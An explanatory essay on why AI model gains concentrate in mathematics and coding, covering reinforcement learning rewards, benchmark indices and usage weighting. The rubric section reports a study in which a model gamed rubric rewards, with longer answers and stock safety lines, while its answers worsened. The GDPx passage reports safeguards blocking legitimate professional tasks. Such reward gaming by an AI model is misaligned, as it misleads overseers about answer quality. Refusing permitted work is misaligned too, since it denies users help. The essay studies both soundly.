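AI models' answers to voting questions have probably improved since 2024. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, most testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported that nearly a third of answers were incomplete or outdated. The tests used different questions and different definitions of an error, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

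Developers' own figures allow a more direct comparison between versions. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 2% for the model, compared with 9.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) found that earlier versions of the announcement had given 4.2% and 12.2%, and that OpenAI kept changing the metric after publication. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available models perform.

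Both pairs of figures fall by seven or eight percentage points. If OpenAI's prompts resembled ordinary requests, someone who asked 100 questions would get seven or eight fewer answers with a false statement. That would be a large gain on everyday questions, but a user who rarely checks answers could miss it. These percentages cannot be compared with Astra's much higher rate on AA-Omniscience, because that benchmark uses only difficult questions and its rate excludes the ones a model gets right.

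### Clocks and other simple failures

Models can also fail at things that most people find easy. Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, but in Stanford HAI's 2026 report the best model at reading clock faces got only about half of them right, compared with about 90% for people. That model was GPT-5.4, which scored 50.6% (Agarwal, 2026, *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*).

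The best of these scores is low, but it is about 37 points higher than the best score less than a year earlier. The Decoder reported that in the first results from ClockBench, the test that produced these scores, the best model read only 13.3% of the clocks correctly. Reading clocks is easy for people, and few of them need a chatbot for it. The 2026 scores predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so today's best models may read clocks much better.

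Models' errors in reading clocks come partly from perception rather than a lack of knowledge about clocks. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels, but often failed when it stopped short. A clock's hour hand usually stops short, so the model has to extend its line to the numbers.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily help models read clocks. In an older ranking, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its reasoning version. The versions may differ in other ways, but the methods that improved mathematics did not improve clock reading in these models.

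Misunderstanding a request is a more serious failure, because it can spoil the answer to any question. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and that most people's feedback on it has been negative. This is a commentator's judgement rather than a measurement, but Altman also acknowledged at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with".

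## What training on checkable answers improves

The leading explanation for the large gains in mathematics, programming and security is that developers use automatic checks of a model's answers in training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that get a high score, or reward. A reward computed by an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

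### From attempts to rewards

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The model writes 16 patches, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. A computer runs the project's tests on every patch and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful patches more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this with thousands of tasks.

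The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest of its group. One common rule, which Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) use in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{-i}}{\sigma}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, μ₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other attempts, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of the 16 patches pass, each of those four gets a weight of +1.79, and each of the 12 failures gets −0.60. Nobody has to write a correct patch for the model to copy or point out which line was wrong.

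Raj and colleagues discard a group if all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, because there is nothing to compare. A model that fixes a bug half the time will almost always produce a mix of passes and failures. But one that fixes it 99% of the time will pass all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups, so most of the computing used on that bug is wasted. Developers therefore need harder tasks as a model improves. This procedure doesn't depend on how often people ask a question, but the search for harder tasks leads towards problems that few people have.

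A request to make an email kinder is much harder to train on, because a program can't check whether the recipient will feel better. Developers usually score such answers with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score only predicts what people will like, so it may be wrong in ways that a passing test is not.

### Karpathy's argument

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy used this difference to explain why people disagree so strongly about AI. His post, reproduced by Thread Reader, describes two groups who talk past each other. The first group tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and laughs at its mistakes, such as giving a bad answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The second group pays for agents such as Codex and Claude Code and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They have watched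 an agent finish programming work they would have expected to take days or weeks.

Karpathy argues that paying for the best model would not remove the disagreement, because even someone who spends $200 a month will find the gains "peaky", with much less improvement in search, writing and advice than in technical work. He says programming and security improve more because they offer verifiable rewards, and because they are worth more to business customers, which leads developers to assign the largest part of their teams to them.

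The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* connects the first reason to an earlier essay by Karpathy. With older software, programmers could automate a task if they could specify exactly how to do it. Karpathy argues that with AI, being able to verify the result matters more.

OpenAI's statements support the second reason. Altman said that GPT-5.2's writing had suffered because the company had "limited bandwidth" and had put technical skills first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Competition for business customers was one motive. When GPT-5.2 came out, Fortune (2025) described coding as one of the most competitive uses of AI within companies, and reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses by some figures. However, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said in the same article that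 the company had also increased the resources devoted to ChatGPT in general.

Karpathy's two reasons have different implications for writing. If the main obstacle is that nobody can check whether an email is good, writing will lag even when a developer tries hard to improve it. If the main obstacle is money, writing can catch up as soon as a developer makes it a priority.

### Whether the gains carry over

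The lack of a check for emails would matter less if training on mathematics also improved a model's emails. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. One pair was DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1, both built from the same base model. They also tested the ordinary models with a tool for running Python code and two worked examples of each task. The table gives the DeepSeek pair's scores in per cent.

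| Task | V3 | R1 | V3 with code and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 22.1 | 84.2 | 71.6 |
| AIME problems | 34.1 | 70.6 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 51.1 | 86.6 | 78.2 |
| Writing under strict constraints | 33.3 | 41.0 | 77.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 35.6 | 36.2 | 56.7 |
| Listing unrelated words | 76.3 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
| Correcting typos | 50.2 | 48.4 | 80.4 |
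| Reading comprehension | 55.1 | 51.3 | 69.5 |

R1 was far better at formal reasoning, somewhat better at following instructions, and slightly worse at two language tasks. The typo test has only 45 texts, so the fall from 50.2% to 48.4% amounts to less than one text and could easily be chance. It matters more that R1's training produced no improvement on this test, because V3 reached 80.4% with code and examples, so there was plenty of room to improve.

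The other pairs show a less clear pattern. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 gained 14 and 34 percentage points on the two instruction tests and 16.5 on the AIME, so it improved on more than mathematics. Code and examples also lowered the typo score of the ordinary Qwen 3 model.

DeepSeek's training of R1 combined verifiable rewards with reward models, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small four-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 prompts each. They varied the kind of prompt and reward, and kept the rest of the training nearly the same. The chat score is the percentage of answers that an AI judge preferred to a reference model's, corrected for length.

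| Prompts and reward | Competition mathematics | Programming | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on checkable mathematics improved chat, but training on chat requests improved it more than twice as much. The chat training also raised the mathematics score by nearly as much as the mathematics training did, although its reward model was never given a correct answer. The results were similar for a model twice as large. At this scale, a verifiable reward was not necessary to improve mathematics.

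The size of the improvement in chat is uncertain. When Yin and colleagues repeated the judging with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model trained on checked mathematics won only 8.9% of comparisons, so its gain under that judge was at most nine percentage points. The model trained on chat won 21.9%. The starting model had also not yet learned to act as an assistant, so part of the improvement may come from learning to answer requests at all, which frontier models already do.

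Training on more chat prompts kept improving chat after mathematics had almost stopped improving. Going from 1,000 prompts to 5,000 raised the chat score from 34.8 to 61.2 but the mathematics score only from 76.4 to 79.2. (The larger sets also got more rounds of training.) This favours Karpathy's second reason, because it suggests developers could improve everyday answers by working on them more. On the harder AIME problems, however, training with the automatic check scored slightly higher than chat training, 14.3% against 11.7%. Its advantage may be much larger on research problems, where a reward model probably can't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing wrong one.

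The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on chat and then on mathematics with checked answers, its chat score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, though a second chat test showed no loss. Training on a mix of chat and mathematics prompts with one reward model gave scores of 54.0 for chat and 78.6 for mathematics. Developers can therefore improve both, but training on one can partly undo gains in the other.

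### Gains in unexpected places

Training a model on code can improve its performance on other tasks more reliably than its programming. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, trained six models with three to nine billion parameters on 1,706 Python solutions that had passed automatic tests. The average score on five question-answering tests rose for all six models, by between 0.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Mathematics scores rose for four models. Programming scores rose for only three, and one model's fell by 6.5 points.

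These models learned by imitating finished solutions, not by being rewarded for their own attempts, so the study shows what models can learn from code rather than what reinforcement learning does. The questions covered science, finance, law and medical calculation, and were more like exam questions than requests for advice. The gains also depended partly on two science tests. Yu and colleagues separately checked 60 versions, each trained on one type of code. All 60 had a higher average when every test was counted, but only 45 did without those two.

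A higher score may also come from a change in how a model presents its answers. Raj and colleagues trained a model that covers English and eight Indian languages, with rewards for tasks such as mathematics, structured data and office tools. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only three billion at a time. Its score on the MATH benchmark rose by 36 points, or by 34.8 if every question counts equally. The share of answers in which the model marked its final result with a box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%. Among boxed answers, accuracy hardly changed, from 91.1% to 92.6%. The effect of the extra boxes is about

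$$(0.916 - 0.552) \times 91.1 \approx 33.1 \text{ points}$$

or 95% of the gain. Some of the original model's unboxed answers may have been correct, or it may have failed to finish those problems. Raj and colleagues did not regrade them, so the real improvement in mathematics is unknown. Format explains much less in Yin and colleagues' experiment, where only 1.8% of the untrained model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format.

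Raj and colleagues' model also got worse at finding answers in a supplied passage in Indian languages, a skill its users need. Its score on a test of this skill fell by 19.3 points in those languages but rose by 11.7 in English. No reward depended on answering in an Indian language, and answers in the Latin alphabet received higher rewards on average. A second version, also trained to follow instructions in Indian languages, recovered the loss but scored 13 points lower than the first on a programming test.

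Most of these experiments used small open models, because most researchers cannot afford to retrain a frontier model many times. Skills may transfer between fields more easily in larger models. Larger models also start from a much higher level, so the first few thousand training tasks probably make less difference.

### Written criteria as rewards

Developers can train on open-ended work without a single right answer if they write down what a good answer needs. Another AI model judges whether each criterion is met. In the formula that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the reward is

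$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *s*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion. For an email declining an invitation, the criteria might be that it clearly declines (weight 3), thanks the host (2) and stays under 100 words (1). A warm, short email that forgets to decline would earn 3/6, or 0.5. One that declines and thanks the host but runs too long would earn 5/6, or 0.83.

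Such rewards work at least for following instructions. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Command R7B, a small Cohere model, with checklists written by one AI model and scored by another. The model became much better at following instructions, and its score on competition mathematics rose by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points, although the training included no mathematics. The instruction test uses requirements that a program can check, so it doesn't show whether the model's tone or judgement improved.

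*Autorubric* (2026) trained another small model using criteria written by experts, about seven per request. The AI judge cost about $12 for the whole run. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. The result is therefore more encouraging for requests about tone, such as making an email kinder, than for factual questions, such as those about a medicine.

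The main risk is that the model learns to satisfy the criteria without giving a better answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with medical questions. AI judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When judges of the same kind compared the answers without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. No people took part in this comparison, but the reversal shows that the reward can rise while the answers get worse.

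According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), about 90% of the weight in that experiment was on criteria that rewarded the model for mentioning something. The model went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%, but it did worse on criteria about what to leave out. It wrote longer answers with more claims, and a stock line about seeing a doctor could earn credit for safety.

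*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tries to improve the criteria before training begins, since every method of this kind depends on their quality. According to The Decoder, there were rumours in the summer of 2025 of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI that would extend reinforcement learning to every field, but nothing concrete had appeared by April 2026. For now, developers can train models on open-ended work, but the reward is less reliable than one from a test suite.

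### Training data and older products

Models don't always improve much on tasks with checkable answers. Reading a clock has one correct answer, yet even strong models have often misread clocks. The year a bridge opened is also easy to check, but rewarding a model for getting one bridge's year right doesn't teach it the year for another. Conversely, office workers' ratings of AI answers rose steadily up to mid-2025, although no program could check most of that work.

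Answers that are already good improve little because they have little room to improve, but models had plenty of room to improve at reading clocks. Developers' choices about what to train on explain that case better. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes progress as piecemeal. To improve a model in one programming language or one corner of medicine, researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of text about it, remove the poor examples and rephrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated websites for it to practise on. Developers have little reason to do the same for clocks. Automatic checks make such practice cheaper, so this explanation often predicts the same gains as Karpathy's.

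These choices involve trade-offs, because a model can train on only so much text. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on about ten trillion tokens, either with pure code (programs without explanations) or with more of the other text in its place. The models trained with pure code were better at programming but about 14% worse at mathematics. Mathematical text had mixed effects on programming, raising scores on some competition tasks by up to 37% and lowering scores on reasoning about code by up to 17%. So developers can't rely on one kind of technical training to improve every technical skill, let alone everyday answers.

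Some people have seen little progress because they were using an old model. When Karpathy wrote his post, ChatGPT's voice mode still gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, and Willison (2026) described it as a model from the GPT-4o era. People may well have assumed that the voice model was OpenAI's best.

OpenAI replaced this model in July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that the new voice model handles the conversation and passes difficult questions to a frontier model, initially GPT-5.5. On a test of finding obscure information on the web, the score rose from 0.7% to 75.2% at the highest reasoning setting, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. On graduate-level science questions, it rose from 45.3% to 84.2%. More than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT by voice or dictation, so a large gain reached ordinary users at once,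 mostly because OpenAI connected them to a model it already had. Free users got a smaller version, which scored 31.6% on the web test.

The model people use in chat still depends on their plan. Since October, the free and Go plans have used GPT-6 Luna for chat, while more expensive plans use GPT-6 Sol and Pro subscribers have an option that uses GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). New models also tend to reach chat later than they reach the tools for work and programming. GPT-6 Sol reached chat about two weeks later, and a chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol followed the work release by about a week, as Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*. These delays are too short to explain why someone has noticed no improvement for two years, but years on a weaker plan might explain it.

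Older products also can't explain why creative writing has improved only slightly on Arena, where voters compare the newest models directly. A better explanation is that developers lack a reliable way to reward good prose in training, or that they chose to work on something else.

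## How overall scores weigh different tasks

A new model may be much better at proofs and hardly better at creative writing, but people often describe its progress with a single number. That number depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI reported that month in *The Epoch Brief*. The index doesn't account for how often people ask for each kind of task.

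### How the index joins different tests

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so old and new models often have no test in common. The index links them through models tested on several benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores Epoch AI used in an earlier version of the index. The mock AIME is a set of practice problems for the AIME, a mathematics contest.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
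|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 has no FrontierMath score here and GPT-5 has no GSM8K score, but both have mock AIME scores, which link the easiest test (GSM8K) to the hardest (FrontierMath).

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model *m* has an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The expected score is

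$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A program estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance which tests are hard. A test counts as hard if models that do well on other tests do badly on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the research behind this method.

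The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model whose ability rises from 145 to 150 should therefore go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The same gain in ability is much harder to detect near the top of a test. If a model's score is *s*, one more point of ability raises the score by about α*s*(1 − *s*), where α is the test's slope. With ARC-AGI's slope, that is 5.3 percentage points for a model at 50%, 1.0 for one at 95% and 0.2 for one at 99%. Epoch AI assumes that scores also vary less by chance near the top, but this only partly offsets the smaller increases. Saturated tests therefore do little to separate the newest models, whose overall scores depend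 mainly on tests they still often fail.

An everyday skill can strongly affect the overall score if models are bad at it and the index tests it. But once models handle 95% of requests for that skill well, the tests have much less influence, even if a new model halves the remaining errors.

### What a point means

Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because these values are arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful. Fable 5.2's score of 174, for example, doesn't mean it is 16% better than GPT-5. Epoch AI intends a ten-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

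When the index was new, a rise of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that were still true, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would mean almost five doublings, from GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes to about 64 hours. METR's longest horizon in November was 27 hours, which suggests about seven points per doubling, although METR now uses different tasks.

Differences of a few points are uncertain. Lee reported a score of 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November its score had risen to 169. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested that model again. The three-point change is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead over Astra.

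### Which tests count

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Because of the last requirement, the index tends to leave out tasks that models have mastered. The method also needs results between 0 and 1, so it excludes ratings such as Arena scores, which are among the few large measures of how people judge answers to their own questions.

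The general index also includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Mythos Preview's sudden improvement at writing exploits could hardly have affected it directly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for writing or advice.

The separate scores can change which model looks best. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and had a record 170 in mathematics. But Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164, so a programmer who relied on the overall score would have picked the weaker model for the job.

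Epoch AI scales each of these scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, which limits their use for testing the field claim. If models had improved twice as fast in mathematics as in software for several years, the two scores would still have risen together. The scores can show a sudden jump in one field, but not which field has gained more over the long term.

Astra showed no overall progress on an index with different tests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Fable 5.1. Lee had put Astra four points above Sol and two above Fable 5.1, a record. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the nine tests in the Intelligence Index, which do not include FrontierMath, where Astra did extremely well.

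Scores can also miss gains in efficiency. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, Astra scored only two points higher than Sol but used a third as many tokens.

### One general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is Epoch AI's main reason for combining them. Epoch AI measured this tendency with rank correlations, which compare the order of models on two tests. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks the median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of tests from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI's technical notes swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

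Correlations between scores can be high even when gains are very uneven, because they depend on the order of the models, not the size of the improvements. Suppose five successive models score 90%, 91%, 92%, 93% and 94% on everyday questions, and 5%, 20%, 45%, 70% and 95% on mathematics. The rank correlation is 1, but the total gain is four percentage points on everyday questions and 90 on mathematics.

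Comparing models from very different years also raises the correlation. Suppose three old models and three new ones take two tests, and every new model beats every old one on both. Within each generation, the order on one test is the exact reverse of the order on the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation for all six is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{6 \times 35} = 0.54$$

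This figure would mislead someone choosing between the three new models, because the best of them on one test is the worst on the other. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. METR's results, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also share only about five models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for more than one pattern in the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that explains as much of the rest as possible. The first component explains about half of the variation. It gives positive and fairly similar weights to tests of science, mathematics, coding and other skills, so it behaves like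 a general ability.

The second component is much smaller. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores.

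A strong general component could reflect one underlying ability that improves everything when it rises. Or models may have many separate skills that improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Both explanations would produce much the same correlations. The Claude pattern slightly favours separate skills, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If skills are mostly separate, everyday answers will improve only when developers work on them. Yin and colleagues' training experiments suggest something in between, since training on mathematics improved chat, but less than half as much as training on chat did.

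The general component may also have weakened. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed four older tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. This would fit growing unevenness, but the later figure comes from only four models. The tests were also nearly saturated, and chance affects the order more when scores bunch near the top.

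### Weighting by use and by value

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose everyday requests make up 90% of messages, coding 7%, and mathematics 3%. With a new model, the share of requests answered well rises by 2 percentage points for everyday requests, 40 for coding, and 60 for mathematics.

| Kind of request | Share of messages | Gain in percentage points | Points added to the average, weighted by messages | Points added if a specialised message is worth ten ordinary ones |
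|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Coding | 7% | 40 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| Mathematics | 3% | 60 | 1.8 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100% | – | 6.4 | about 25 |

An index that counted the three kinds equally would show an average gain of 34 points. Weighting them by their share of messages lowers the average to 6.4 points, 72% of which comes from the tenth of messages that concern coding or mathematics. Someone who asks only everyday questions could notice a gain of two points, about a third of the usage-weighted average.

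The last column assumes that each message about coding or mathematics is worth ten ordinary ones. The average is then

$$\frac{0.9 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 60}{0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3} \approx 25$$

The factor of ten is a guess, and usage counts can't determine the right one. A company that sells software might choose a higher factor, while someone who uses a chatbot to understand a diagnosis might value that answer more than any program.

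The weights also affect which improvements get noticed. If the developer raised the everyday gain from two points to five, the equal-weight average would rise only from 34 to 35, but the usage-weighted average would rise from 6.4 to 9.1. A developer aiming for a high score on an equal-weight index would have little reason to make this improvement, although it would give users many more good answers.

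### Alternatives to a single average

Researchers at Google DeepMind propose reporting how uneven a model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model's score on each task with people's scores. If people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, a model that scores *x* gets

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A jaggedness profile shows these values side by side, with extremes capped at limits such as −3 and 3. The jaggedness index is their standard deviation. It is zero if a model has the same value on every task, even if the model is worse than people at all of them.

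The paper's example uses two tasks, the 2025 AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On the AIME, human contestants averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%, against 64.2% for people, which is 1.02 standard deviations below. These results give it a jaggedness index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both tasks, by 2.29 standard deviations on the AIME and 0.47 on ARC-AGI-1. Its index was lower, at 0.91, mostly because it was much better at the visual puzzles.

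Part of such a fall can come from the tests. The AIME has 15 questions, so no model can score more than 2.50 standard deviations above the contestants' average. Once a model is close to that limit, further progress in mathematics stops affecting the index, and the model can only appear to become smoother. The two human groups are also very different. Gemini would have looked much stronger at mathematics, and therefore more jagged, if it had been compared with ordinary adults instead of contestants.

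Morris and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the method, not to measure Gemini overall. They also suggest building profiles from the tasks people actually give to AI, and comparing a model's unevenness on benchmarks with the unevenness its users experience. A large difference could mean that people have trouble getting good results from the model, or that the benchmarks don't resemble real requests. This comparison would address the complaint about invisible progress more directly than the jaggedness index does.

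Another approach is to keep a statistical model like Epoch AI's but give each AI model several abilities. With two, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1 C_1 + a_2 C_2 - d)}}$$

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the model's abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how much each ability matters on the benchmark, and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than contestants at mathematics but worse than most people at visual puzzles. No single number can place it correctly against people on both tasks, but two abilities can. The drawback is that most models have taken only a few of the tests, so many combinations of abilities fit the scores about equally well, and researchers have to add assumptions to choose between them. The method also can't find an ability that none of the tests measures. Without good tests of advice or conversation, an index with several abilities may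 still describe only specialised work in more detail.

SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, argues for selecting tasks by their economic value. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from fields that can make the most of a frontier model, so they think choosing tasks by each industry's share of the economy would be a mistake. Their benchmark covers only 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at its launch in early November 2026, with 12%. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues had recorded 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2.

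Such low scores leave plenty of room to measure future models, but a single average hides large differences between fields. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Opus 5.5 was best at chip design, GPT-6 Astra at materials science, and Gemini 4 Carbon at biology, probably because Gemini's safeguards blocked fewer requests. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without the three fields where safeguards most often interfere. They consider both rankings defensible, since the full ranking measures what customers can get from a model and the second is closer to what the model can do. The top scores are also close. If all 206 tasks count equally, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by about six tasks, which could be chance.

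GDPx is openly a measure of something other than everyday quality. Kan and colleagues agree with critics on social media that OpenAI's newest models are very unpleasant to work with, but think most of these critics don't have problems hard enough to reveal how capable the models are. Both judgements can be right, since someone who wants help with a difficult letter may be better off with a pleasant, attentive model than with one that is ahead in materials science.

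### Whether gains can share a scale

A deeper objection is that no set of weights can fix a scale on which equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI tests, unlike thermometers, usually show only which of two models is better, not by how much.

The ECI avoids raw percentages, but the size of its steps depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose. With that curve, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% count as equal gains in ability. If Epoch AI had used the bell curve behind IQ scores instead, the third gain would be about a fifth smaller than the first. The essay describes this as a fairly minor problem, since another reasonable curve would leave the broad trend much the same.

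Its greater concern is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers keep making tests that separate the current models. If their new tests covered a wider or narrower range of ability, a steady rise in the index could reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Epoch AI's method can separate these effects only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of curve, and there is little reason to expect this across chess puzzles, science questions and programming.

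Different measures can give very different impressions of the same progress. Epoch AI's index has risen in a fairly straight line, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. If task length in hours were the true scale of capability, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

This objection is strong against claims that models have gained, say, twice as much ability in mathematics as in writing. It matters less for the usage-weighted average, which requires only a count of good answers. But someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer, and whether one more correct proof is worth as much as one more good recipe.

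### What a model release should report

OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with results on scientific computing, puzzles, research mathematics, command-line work and automation. It also showed ordinary tasks, such as finding a paediatrician or an apartment. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for Sol. People could well notice the speedup, but the test doesn't measure the quality of advice or writing.

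Readers also need to know the test conditions. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test, with the standard software connecting the model to the test, and 99.9% with another version. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

A more useful announcement would compare the new model with its predecessor on the same requests, with the same tools, reasoning effort and budget. The requests would include specialised tests and a random sample of what people ask. OpenAI already sorts a million ChatGPT messages a month by topic, so it could draw such a sample with topics in the right proportions. The main results for the invented model above, with invented starting levels, would fit in a small table.

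| Kind of request | Share of messages | Good answers, older model | Good answers, newer model | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 88% | 90% | 17% |
| Coding | 7% | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| Mathematics | 3% | 20% | 80% | 75% |

Score levels show how much room for improvement remains after a small gain. Here, one everyday answer in ten is still bad. If the everyday score had risen from 97% to 99% instead, the same two-point gain would have removed two-thirds of the errors. Listing the shares and gains separately also lets readers substitute their own shares. A programmer who asks about code half the time and everyday matters the other half would calculate an average gain of 21 points.

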